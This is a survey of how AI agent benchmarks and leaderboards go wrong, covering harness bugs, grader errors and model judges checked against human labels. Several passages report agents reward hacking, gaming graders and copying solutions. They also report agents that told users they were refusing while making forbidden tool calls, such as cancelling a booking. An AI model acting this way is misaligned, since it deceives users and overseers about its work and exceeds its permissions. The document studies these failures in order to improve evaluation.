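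Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires anyone who submits results to include the transcript of every passing trial. The maintainers give a trial a score of zero if it involved reward hacking, and remove the submission if they find deliberate cheating.

Whether a flaw in a task invalidates a score depends on what the score is supposed to support. Suppose an airline's evaluators leave the expected database where the agent can read it, but the transcript shows that the agent never opened it. The agent's pass is still good evidence that it can do the task. The next agent could pass by reading that database, so the evaluators should fix the flaw but keep the first result.

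This only works if reviewers can tell when an agent has used a shortcut. Shao and colleagues tested a model judge on 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled. It detected 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine ones. Contamination is even harder to detect because an agent can write down a memorized answer without looking anything up.

There is also plenty of evidence that agents use shortcuts. NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed transcripts from its own agent evaluations and found cases of agents looking up solutions and gaming graders. NIST also cites Scale AI's finding that models' performance fell by about 15% when they couldn't reach Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks used to test them.

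Closing one shortcut in a benchmark may leave others open. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, which stopped nearly all of BenchJack's original methods. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones, and its success rate fell by more than half on only four of the patched benchmarks. On those four, repeated rounds of repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%. The others had problems that patches couldn't fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

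### How much flaws change rankings

An audit can show that a flaw exists and how many tasks it affects, but not how much it changed a ranking. A broken task that every agent fails lowers all their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. Researchers have to repair the benchmark and score the agents again to measure the effect on the ranking.

*Benchmarks as Software* found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and repaired them. Each task in the benchmark had already received an average of three hours of human review, according to the blogger jonathanpgabor in *Every Benchmark is Broken*. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96).

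Stricter tests had a more visible effect on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-ABS added tests designed to catch plausible but wrong repairs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that these tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs that had previously passed, or about 20%. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), all 30 leading submissions changed rank. Submissions with similar scores can swap places after a small change, so the number that moved is little evidence of how far they moved.

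The new tests can also be wrong. Before calculating those results, SWE-ABS revised or removed its tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they depended on details of the official repair. If similar faults remain, some of the 2,184 rejected repairs may be correct.

### The case for publishing an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for anyone who publishes a ranking. The trail would include how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests contain, what its maintainers did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are known to be cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a separate score for them.

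Labels for individual tasks would be especially useful, because other researchers could drop the faulty tasks and recalculate the ranking from existing results. OpenAI released its labels when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but Ganhotra points out that it didn't release labels for either of its 2026 audits.

Publishing a full list of the tests' hidden requirements would also help developers train models to pass those tests. Maintainers could reduce this risk by publishing the details only for retired tasks and sharing the rest only with outside auditors.

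Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark but disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or how anyone had checked it.

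## Errors and differences in the software that runs the evaluation

A benchmark with sound tasks and tests can still produce a wrong score if the evaluation harness skips the grader, miscounts costs or shuts down a container too early. Researchers can look for such errors by recomputing published scores from saved transcripts, which is cheap and can prove that a particular score is wrong if the transcripts contain enough detail. They can also rerun the same model with one part of the setup changed. This measures the effect of the change, but it costs far more and requires repeat runs to rule out chance.

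### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Much of the evidence from saved transcripts concerns the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking led by researchers at Princeton University. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They wanted scores that readers could compare. Earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same agent harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

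HAL's evaluation harness accepts any agent with a small standard interface, runs trials in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, and logs every model call and its cost. Kapoor and colleagues say that this cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours and eliminates common bugs. They also published the logs, and when they analyzed them, they found a serious fault in Few-Shot, an agent harness that gave the model worked examples of airline tasks. Some of those examples came from the test itself. In December 2025, HAL announced on its results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, that it had removed Few-Shot's scores.

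### An agent that was graded half the time

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited HAL and the τ²-bench leaderboard from their published files, without running any agents. Its main finding concerns τ-bench's airline tasks, on which HAL had run nine models in two agent harnesses: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and Generalist, meant for many kinds of work. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall and trailed with eight of the nine models. A reader could conclude that using a general-purpose harness lowers accuracy on specialised work.

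The real cause was how Generalist ended its conversations. τ-bench runs the grader only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human clerk, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often finished its work, sent a closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never ran and the harness stored a zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's trials but only 51% of Generalist's.

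Liu replayed the agent's tool calls from each ungraded trial in the same version of the airline environment and graded the results by τ-bench's own rule. Generalist's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and Tool-Calling's barely changed, which left the two tied. To check the method, Liu also replayed trials that HAL had graded. The replay matched HAL's grade for 97% of Tool-Calling's trials and 84% of Generalist's. In nearly all of the Generalist mismatches, HAL had recorded a pass and the replay gave a fail, so 0.43 is more likely to be too low than too high under τ-bench's rule.

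However, that rule is lenient. Most of the gain came from tasks where the reference solution only reads the database, so an agent passes by leaving it unchanged. The comparison is fair because the rule applies to both harnesses, but 0.43 may overstate how often Generalist helped customers. On tasks that require a change, its success rate rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In each of the 23 trials that newly passed on those tasks, the agent had made the required change, so HAL had recorded real successes as failures. Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, and each model's result comes from only one or two runs.

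### Doubled costs and the grader's actions

HAL also publishes the cost of each run so that readers can find agents that are accurate and cheap. Its logging software often recorded a single model call twice, once for an outer function and once for the call inside it, and HAL counted both. This exactly doubled the reported cost of 70 of the 134 runs with logs, while 46 had the correct cost. For example, HAL listed a cost of $149.98 for Claude Opus 4.1 at its high reasoning setting on 50 *TAU-bench Airline* tasks, but Liu's total is $74.99.

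HAL doubled only some of the costs, which can change how agents rank on cost. An agent that costs $40 can appear at $80, behind one that costs $60. Doubling every cost would have kept the order the same.

The saved records contain another error. τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution using the same software object that ran the agent's calls, and this object adds every call to one list. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's calls in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent hadn't called any tools but appeared to have carried out the entire reference solution. Training a model on these records would partly train it on the reference solutions.

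The grader's calls are also hard to remove afterwards. They usually come at the end of a record, but Generalist's closing message sometimes follows them. Liu's first count, sent to HAL in September 2026, missed 73 trials for this reason, and Liu later corrected it.

### Grading old transcripts with new code

When benchmark developers revise their graders, old scores stop being comparable with new ones. τ²-bench has a command that regrades saved transcripts with the current code. Liu tried it with several versions and found three kinds of change.

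The developers had announced one of them, a set of corrections to the grading of banking tasks, which moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 submissions. Another update revised the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The list of changes mentioned these fixes but didn't warn that scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones. When Liu re-graded 800 older trials, 77 results changed, some to pass and others to fail, and two models swapped places.

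The third change was a mistake. Four files of telecom results came from a "solo" setup, in which the agent can use the customer's tools as well as its own. The re-grading command recognises this setup by the agent's name, but these files used a slightly different name. The command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so every replayed call to one of them failed. It warned about individual calls but didn't stop, and it reported scores 59 to 82 points lower than the originals, with one falling from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

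### The maintainers' response

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. In the notes, the team says that HAL overstated costs by different amounts in different rows, and that Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. The team also tells users to remove the reference actions before treating a record as the agent's work.

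HAL's published scores and archives haven't changed, so anyone who downloaded them earlier may never see the notes. By 3 November, the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench hadn't answered Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom error was still awaiting approval.

Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu expects to find more elsewhere because the causes are ordinary. For example, every interactive benchmark needs a rule for when a conversation has ended, and each new agent harness may end it differently.

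### Different rules for the same trials

Even when the harness works as intended, evaluators have to decide what to count. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) scored saved results from several benchmarks under more than one rule. On SWE-bench Verified, two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o were 15.6 points apart when a missing repair counted as a failure, and 13.3 points apart when tasks without a submitted repair were left out. One agent had submitted nothing on 50 of the 500 tasks, and the other had submitted nothing on four.

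On τ-bench, scores differed by up to 16.9 points depending on whether the grader compared databases or tool calls, and the choice reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest difference, 20.9 points, was on MLE-bench, which uses past data-science competitions. 34.2% of the saved entries scored above the median, but only 13.3% would have won a gold medal. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

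Masters and colleagues also examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped trials alongside its main score.

Researchers can also use saved transcripts to study questions that the original evaluators didn't ask. Masters and colleagues reanalysed responses from a safety test called GAP. In 1,002 (21%) of the 4,855 responses whose text the test had labelled safe, the agent had made a forbidden tool call, nearly always while refusing in its message. In the airline example, the agent would tell the customer it can't cancel the booking and then cancel it.

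### Swapping the agent harness

*Benchmarks as Software* used a repaired version of Terminal-Bench to compare Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, with Terminus-2, the simpler harness that Terminal-Bench supplies as a baseline. With the model unchanged, switching from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered scores by about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 29.9 points for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

Most of the gap came from speed. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times the standard time, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to about 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. *Benchmarks as Software* also found that, under the standard limits, more than half of all failed trials had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

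Smaller gaps are hard to interpret without repeat runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness, while switching models changed it on 26%.

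A statistically significant gap between harnesses in one run can be absent from another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 other tasks, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, which would have looked like a real effect without the first run. Liu and Han calculate that one run per harness on this many tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. With 45 tasks, one run per harness would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

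No harness was best across all seven models, but scores differed between harnesses for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, probably in part because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks. An evaluator who had tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode compares with the other model.

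The choice of harness can affect cost much more than scores. For one model Liu and Han tested, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

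These results don't contradict the 20- and 30-point gaps on Terminal-Bench, because the studies used different models, tasks and time limits. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that the scores of unchanged coding agents varied by no more than 6 points between runs.

A poor connection between the harness and the benchmark can also lower a score. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran the model Kimi-K3 in five harnesses and found that several started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused import errors and repeated retries. Liu and Han cite a more extreme case, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

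### Memory limits and faults outside the agent

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* examines the machines agents work on. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment, whereas the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

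Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings with the same Claude model and the same harness. Three of the settings show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes, but mostly in trials that would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rates rose faster than errors fell, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container ran out of memory before they had written any code. Other models wrote the calculation from scratch and needed much less memory, so the limit affected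 which models' approaches worked.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 problems with ten trials each. Anthropic recommends that evaluators set the guaranteed amount and the shutdown limit separately and publish both. Until they do, it advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points.

Missing software can have a similar effect. *Benchmarks as Software* describes how the company Z.ai repaired Terminal-Bench's containers so that they would work with Claude Code. One repair installed a utility whose absence had crashed the agent. Z.ai reports that these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

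Evaluators have less control over the servers that run the model. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models, is bugs and instability at the companies that provide access to models. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, so two runs under the same name may use different models.

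### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can allow for these differences only if evaluators report their setup. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after two reports gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart, and they couldn't work out which to cite after an afternoon of reading.

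An audit of 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks checked each for five items: the benchmark's exact version, the agent harness and its environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each item scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four papers on older, non-agent tests averaged 0.66. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20.

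None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified its container by a fingerprint of the contents. Some gave a name, but a developer can later give a different container the same name. The harness item applied only to the agent papers, but it doesn't explain their lower average, which would be 0.36 without that item.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and several scores were close calls. SWE-bench, for instance, got a 0 for its harness although the original paper tested models without one. The audit did not assess whether the experiments were sound. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they suggest that evaluation harnesses record the missing details automatically.

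### A nuisance to standardise or part of the product

Researchers who want to compare models usually treat the agent harness as a source of unwanted variation. If every model runs in the same harness, a difference in score is more likely to come from the model. Standardising the harness was one of HAL's aims. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that entrants to Terminal-Bench's leaderboard use different harnesses, though its rules require five trials per task and forbid changes to the limits on time, processors, memory and storage.

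Others argue that the harness is part of the product, since customers never use a model without one. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores, found that picking the best harness improved scores about as much as picking the best model. Scores on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, instead varied more with the model than with the harness. They spanned 16.8 points across 12 models in one harness and 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model. Most of these scores came from single runs.

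Testing every model in the same harness may also favour one model over another. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that developers reportedly train some models for use with a particular harness. Testing each model in its own harness avoids that problem, but then nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the harness. Such results also become outdated quickly, because developers change harnesses much more often than they retrain models.

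Which agent harness to use depends on what the score is for. An airline deciding between two finished agents should test each agent in the harness it will run in once deployed. A researcher asking which model is better should run both models in several harnesses, with repeats. In either case, the evaluation harness should treat all agents alike, because the rule for when to run the grader isn't part of the agents being tested. HAL's shared evaluation harness was meant to ensure this, but it didn't prevent the grading error.

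### Cheap checks on the harness

Liu proposes checks that each take a few lines of code and don't change the tasks or grading rules. The simplest is to publish the share of trials that the grader scored. If Generalist's entry had shown "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%", readers would have known not to compare it with Tool-Calling.

To avoid double counting, the harness should sum costs only from the top-level record of each model call. It should also print the ratio of the total cost across all records to the top-level total. A ratio of exactly two is a clear sign that the harness recorded every call twice.

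The log should record whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader took each action. The grader should also replay the reference solution in a separate environment, so that the replayed calls can't end up in the agent's record.

Every score should be reported with the versions of the grader and task data that produced it. Anyone who re-grades old transcripts should publish the results that changed, as τ²-bench did for its banking tasks. The re-grading command should stop with an error when too many replayed calls return different results from the originals. This check would have caught the telecom mistake. For archives that nobody can correct, Liu suggests including a list of known errors in the download.

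## Automatic verdicts compared with human verdicts on the same work

A program or model that grades trials can give wrong verdicts even when the tasks are sound and the harness works. To measure these errors, researchers ask people to label some of the same trials. They treat the people's verdicts as correct and count how often the grader erred on those trials, and in which direction.

### Four graders and 2,160 customer-service trials

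An airline has no answer key for its deployed agent's conversations, so it may rely on a model judge that reads the transcripts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tests whether such a judge can replace a benchmark's outcome check. Im ran two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each task had 24 trials, 2,160 in total, and three quarters of the trials also tested safeguards against forbidden changes.

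In one trial, a customer asked to cancel a booking, and the agent cancelled it even though the policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely. The outcome check marked the trial as a failure, but the model judge marked it as a pass.

Four graders scored every trial:

- **Outcome check:** τ²-bench's own program compares the final database and the agent's required actions with the reference.
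- **Model judge:** GPT-4.1 mini reads the customer's instructions and the transcript, but not the policy or the reference.
- **Model judge with policy:** The same judge also reads the company's policy.
- **Write rule:** A short program compares two facts, whether the task calls for a change to the database (a "write") and whether the agent made one.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the trials separately. For each one, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether its decision to change the database or leave it alone was right. They could see the policy, the full transcript and the database changes, but not the reference or any grader's verdict. Im chose the 120 trials to cover different patterns of disagreement between the graders, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160.

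The two labellers gave the same answer on 84% of trials for the first question, 75% for the third and 65% for the policy question. They met once to clarify the policy criterion and decided to judge compliance by the situation at the end of the conversation. Agreement on policy rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.31 because both now answered "compliant" more often, which made agreement by chance more likely. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

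The table shows how the graders did on the first question. False passes and false fails are shares of all trials.

| Grader | Agreement with people | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| Write rule | 77% | 22% | 2% |
| Model judge with policy | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Model judge | 58% | 40% | 2% |

By the human standard, the agents failed about 43% of the trials. The model judge passed more than nine in ten of those failures, a specificity of about 8%, and about 97% of the successes, which is its sensitivity. At these rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction would magnify any error in the judge's pass rate about 22 times, so statistical correction can't make its scores reliable.

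The outcome check agreed with the final labels about as often as the two people initially agreed with each other. On the policy question, no grader was useful, because the four graders matched people on only 60 to 67% of trials, while answering "compliant" every time would have matched them on 69%.

Im's main results on the other two questions were the same when the analysis used only labels that both people had initially agreed on. However, the second labeller worked at the same company as Im, and the agents and judges all came from one developer.

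### Eleven forbidden changes

In 11 of the 120 labelled trials, the agent changed the database when it should have left it alone. The model judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im had shortened long transcripts to save space, which could have hidden the evidence, so he repeated the test with full transcripts and two stronger judges. The last column of the table covers the 55 trials in which people answered "yes" to all three questions.

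| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct trials failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write rule | 0 | 2 |
| Outcome check | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, caught every forbidden change when it was given the policy, but it also failed 40 of the 55 correct trials. The policy made it stricter but no better at distinguishing correct trials from incorrect ones. In the weighted results, the agent had handled the request correctly in about half of the trials that Sol failed, so an airline using this judge would waste a lot of time on false alarms. Without the policy, Sol's errors were balanced, at 13% false passes and 13% false fails, and it agreed with people on 74% of trials, which was not significantly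 different from the write rule's 77%.

The rule has a perfect record partly because it uses the benchmark's reference solution to determine whether a task calls for a write, without judging the conversation. None of the model judges had that information. Im also counted a change as forbidden only if people said the decision was wrong and the reference solution called for no write. The rule flags every write that the reference solution doesn't call for, so it could not have missed any of the 11.

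The rule's false alarms are better evidence, because the definitions didn't keep them low. People approved the agent's decision about the database in 67 trials, and the rule failed only six of those. But the rule can't detect whether a change was the right one. If a customer asks to cancel Friday's flight and the agent cancels Monday's, the rule records a pass. People found 53 wrong decisions, and the rule missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

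A company could use the rule on live conversations if it could specify in advance whether each type of request should lead to a change. That is easy for "What is my baggage allowance?" but harder for "Please cancel my booking", because the answer depends on the ticket. For the airline's hardest requests, someone would have to write a program that applies the policy to the booking record.

Eleven cases is also a very small sample. Sol passed six of them (55%) without the policy, but the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 79%.

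### Why consistency is not accuracy

Im ran the original judge twice on each of the 2,160 trials. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the outcome check on only 56.2% of trials.

Repeating a judgement reveals only errors that vary between runs. A judge that treats a polite ending as proof of success will make the same mistake every time it reads the same transcript. If the airline ran this judge ten times per trial and took the majority vote, nearly all the forbidden cancellations would still pass.

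A judge can also be highly consistent because it gives nearly every trial the same verdict. Im's judge passed about 96% of all trials. A judge that passed 95% of trials at random would repeat its verdict about 90% of the time. One that passed every trial would be perfectly consistent and would match the outcome check on 53.4% of trials, only three percentage points less than Im's judge. The kappa for Im's judge and the outcome check, a measure of agreement adjusted for chance, is about 0.07.

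In almost all the disagreements, the judge passed a trial that the outcome check failed. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that the check failed, and failed only 17 that the check passed. The judge's high consistency rules out only one kind of error, although low consistency would have been a clear warning.

### Agents that use phones, browsers and desktops

Grading agents that operate screens poses a different problem, because the evidence is often a long series of screenshots. Much of the later work starts from AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025). According to Im, experts reviewed 1,302 web-agent trials for success, side effects and needless repetition. The researchers then compared the experts' labels with verdicts from 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own programs.

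Five studies from 2026 extend this approach. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* covers agents on Android phones, and *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues) tests agents on a simulated iPhone filled with one fictional user's data. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) breaks long desktop tasks into subgoals and labels every step. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues) checks whether a web agent saw the evidence for its answer. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues) studies agents that call tools based on photos, charts and documents.

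| Study | Sample | Human labels | Agreement with people | Direction or main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | 1,302 web trials | Experts' labels for success, side effects and repetition | 12 judges and the benchmarks' programs compared | Programs counted too few successes |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | 931 Android trials | Success or failure, two to four people per trial | 76–91%, depending on the judge | Strict or lenient, depending on the judge's model |
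| Jang and colleagues | 128 iPhone trials | Success and 1,094 separate criteria | 89% (kappa 0.77) | Lenient on one-app tasks, strict on tasks across several apps |
| Wang and colleagues | 305 desktop tasks | 67,264 labels on single steps | 94% on whether a subgoal was completed | Judge calls too many subgoals feasible |
| Nam and colleagues | 126 web trials | Success, evidence seen and claims supported | 91% (kappa 0.86) | Mostly visual evidence |
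| Ma and colleagues | 100 tool-calling trials | Majority of three experts | 86% (kappa 0.71) | Strict |

These judges did much better than the one in Im's main experiment and, unlike it, weren't lenient. Ma and colleagues' judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passed 34 of 100 trials, while the experts passed 44. It wrongly passed only two of the 56 failures and wrongly failed 12 of the 44 successes. Ma and colleagues chose it partly because it erred on the strict side, and they tell readers to treat its scores as a lower bound.

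Changing the model behind a judge can change whether its errors are mostly false fails or false passes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* ran five existing judging methods with different models and looked at the trials that at least four of the five got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such trials were false fails. The judges often relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were false passes. The judges overlooked conditions in the request, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or accepted work that was only partly done.

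A larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. When Jang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 Mini with the full GPT-5.4, kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.51. The larger model made only one false pass but 27 false fails.

The reported figures conflict on whether the smaller model was stricter or more lenient than people overall. The error counts by task type imply that it passed two fewer trials than people did, but the overall pass rates imply that it passed five more.

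Errors of this size can change the order of a leaderboard. In the Android study, the choice of judge moved agents by up to 13 places among 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. The most accurate judge ranked agents almost as people did (a rank correlation of 0.97). A judge's precision, the share of its passes that were correct, was unrelated to how well it ranked agents. This makes sense because a very strict judge can be right whenever it passes a trial but still fail many good trials, which may come mostly from a few agents. Judges that balanced wrong passes and wrong failures ranked agents best.

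Evaluators can also combine judges to choose the balance between finding more successes and passing fewer failures. With GPT-5-mini and six judging methods, requiring three votes to pass a trial identified 93% of the successes, and 90% of the passes were correct. Requiring five votes raised the share of correct passes to 95% but identified only 67% of the successes. The stricter rule might suit an airline deciding which refunds to approve without further review, but it would be a poor way to measure the agent's success rate.

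### Why agreement varies

Ranking these judges by the agreement column would be a mistake, because the studies gave them different evidence and asked them different questions.

The form of the evidence can affect a judge's agreement with people more than the choice of model does. Nam and colleagues had their judge describe each screenshot in writing, then grade the trial from those notes. It agreed with people 89 to 97% of the time, depending on the length of the trial, compared with 58 to 72% when it graded directly from the screenshots. But notes can leave out evidence. In one trial, they omitted the details in a product photo that supported the agent's answer, so the judge couldn't confirm it.

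In the Android study, giving a simple judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one improved its accuracy by 2 to 7 points. But with the total number of pixels held constant, 192 tiny screenshots gave results 3 to 4 points worse than 48 larger ones, which suggests that extra screenshots are of little use if they are too small for the judge to read.

Some questions are also harder for model judges to answer than others. Wang and colleagues asked people and model judges which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. They scored the answers on a scale that gives rare and common answers equal weight, with 100 as perfect. Their best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 97 on identifying the subgoal, and a second person scored 98. The judge scored only 62 on feasibility, while the person scored 92.

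People marked about 15% of the feasibility labels "no", while the judge marked 5% "no". Giving Sol more time to reason made it less likely to answer "no", which widened the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the question is partly subjective. A menu option can look missing until someone opens the right submenu, so it is hard to say when an agent should conclude that a subgoal is impossible.

Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern on the iPhone. Their judge made no mistakes on 27 criteria about taps and selections, but it disagreed with people on 15% of criteria about what the agent reported to the user. For the airline, this suggests that a judge's agreement with people on whether the agent opened the booking is weak evidence that it will agree with them on whether the agent explained the refusal well.

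When failures are rare, a judge can agree with people on most trials and still miss most failures. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, Im's judge would agree with people on about 92% of trials from an agent that failed only 5% of the time. That is higher than all but one of the figures in the table of studies, but the judge would still pass more than nine in ten failures. The Android, iPhone and *MM-ToolSandBox* samples are more demanding tests because 47 to 65% of their trials were failures.

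Kappa partly adjusts for this, but it also depends on the number of possible answers. Nam and colleagues' judge had only two points more agreement than Jang and colleagues' judge, yet its kappa was 0.86 rather than 0.77. This is probably because *EVIDENT* sorts trials into four groups instead of two, so fewer matches occur by chance.

People and judges can also disagree because the people saw evidence the judge didn't. Im's labellers had the policy and a list of database changes, while the original judge had no policy and sometimes saw only a shortened transcript. Supplying the policy and the full transcript barely changed the weaker judges' results, so missing evidence doesn't explain most of their errors. In one of Nam and colleagues' trials, the disagreement was about standards. A person and one judge accepted an answer based on search results, while two other judges required the agent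 to open the city's official alerts page.

The number of people who label each trial also matters. Jang and colleagues divided the 128 iPhone trials among four people, so each trial had only one human verdict. The judge's agreement with each person ranged from 83% to 96%, but differences between the people can't be separated from differences between the trials they labeled. Ma and colleagues had three experts label the same 100 trials. The experts agreed with a kappa of 0.78, so people could apply the criteria fairly consistently.

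Good agreement between automatic and human verdicts on one agent's work may not extend to other agents. The 128 iPhone trials all came from an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement was 81% on 32 trials by an agent built on GPT-5.4 Mini and 75% on 32 trials by one built on Gemini 3 Flash. Jang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the smaller samples and to less preparation for the people who labelled them.

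Nam and colleagues had three people review 27 trials in which their judge had found that the agent gave a plausible answer without seeing the required evidence. All three confirmed the fault in 25. This is good evidence that the judge was usually right when it flagged a trial, but because the review covered only flagged trials, it doesn't show how many faulty ones the judge missed.

### When program checks are too strict

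Human labels can also expose errors in program checks, which many studies use as ground truth. AgentRewardBench found that the programs supplied with web benchmarks undercounted successes, which can happen when a program recognises only one of several acceptable results.

The Android study found the same tendency in AndroidWorld, a benchmark whose programs inspect the phone's state after each task. People agreed with 98.6% of the passes these programs gave, but the programs passed only 87.2% of the trials that people considered successful. The programs were still more accurate overall (94.6%) than the three model judges tested on the same trials (88.8 to 92.2%). The best of those judges missed fewer successes than the programs did but accepted more failures.

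τ²-bench's outcome check also had more false fails than false passes in Im's sample. An agent's score from a strict program is likely to be too low, and the error will be larger for agents that find unusual but acceptable solutions.

### Patches that pass tests but not review

Tests for code can have the opposite fault. A patch can pass every hidden test even though the project's developers wouldn't accept it. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code, which developers accept by merging them.

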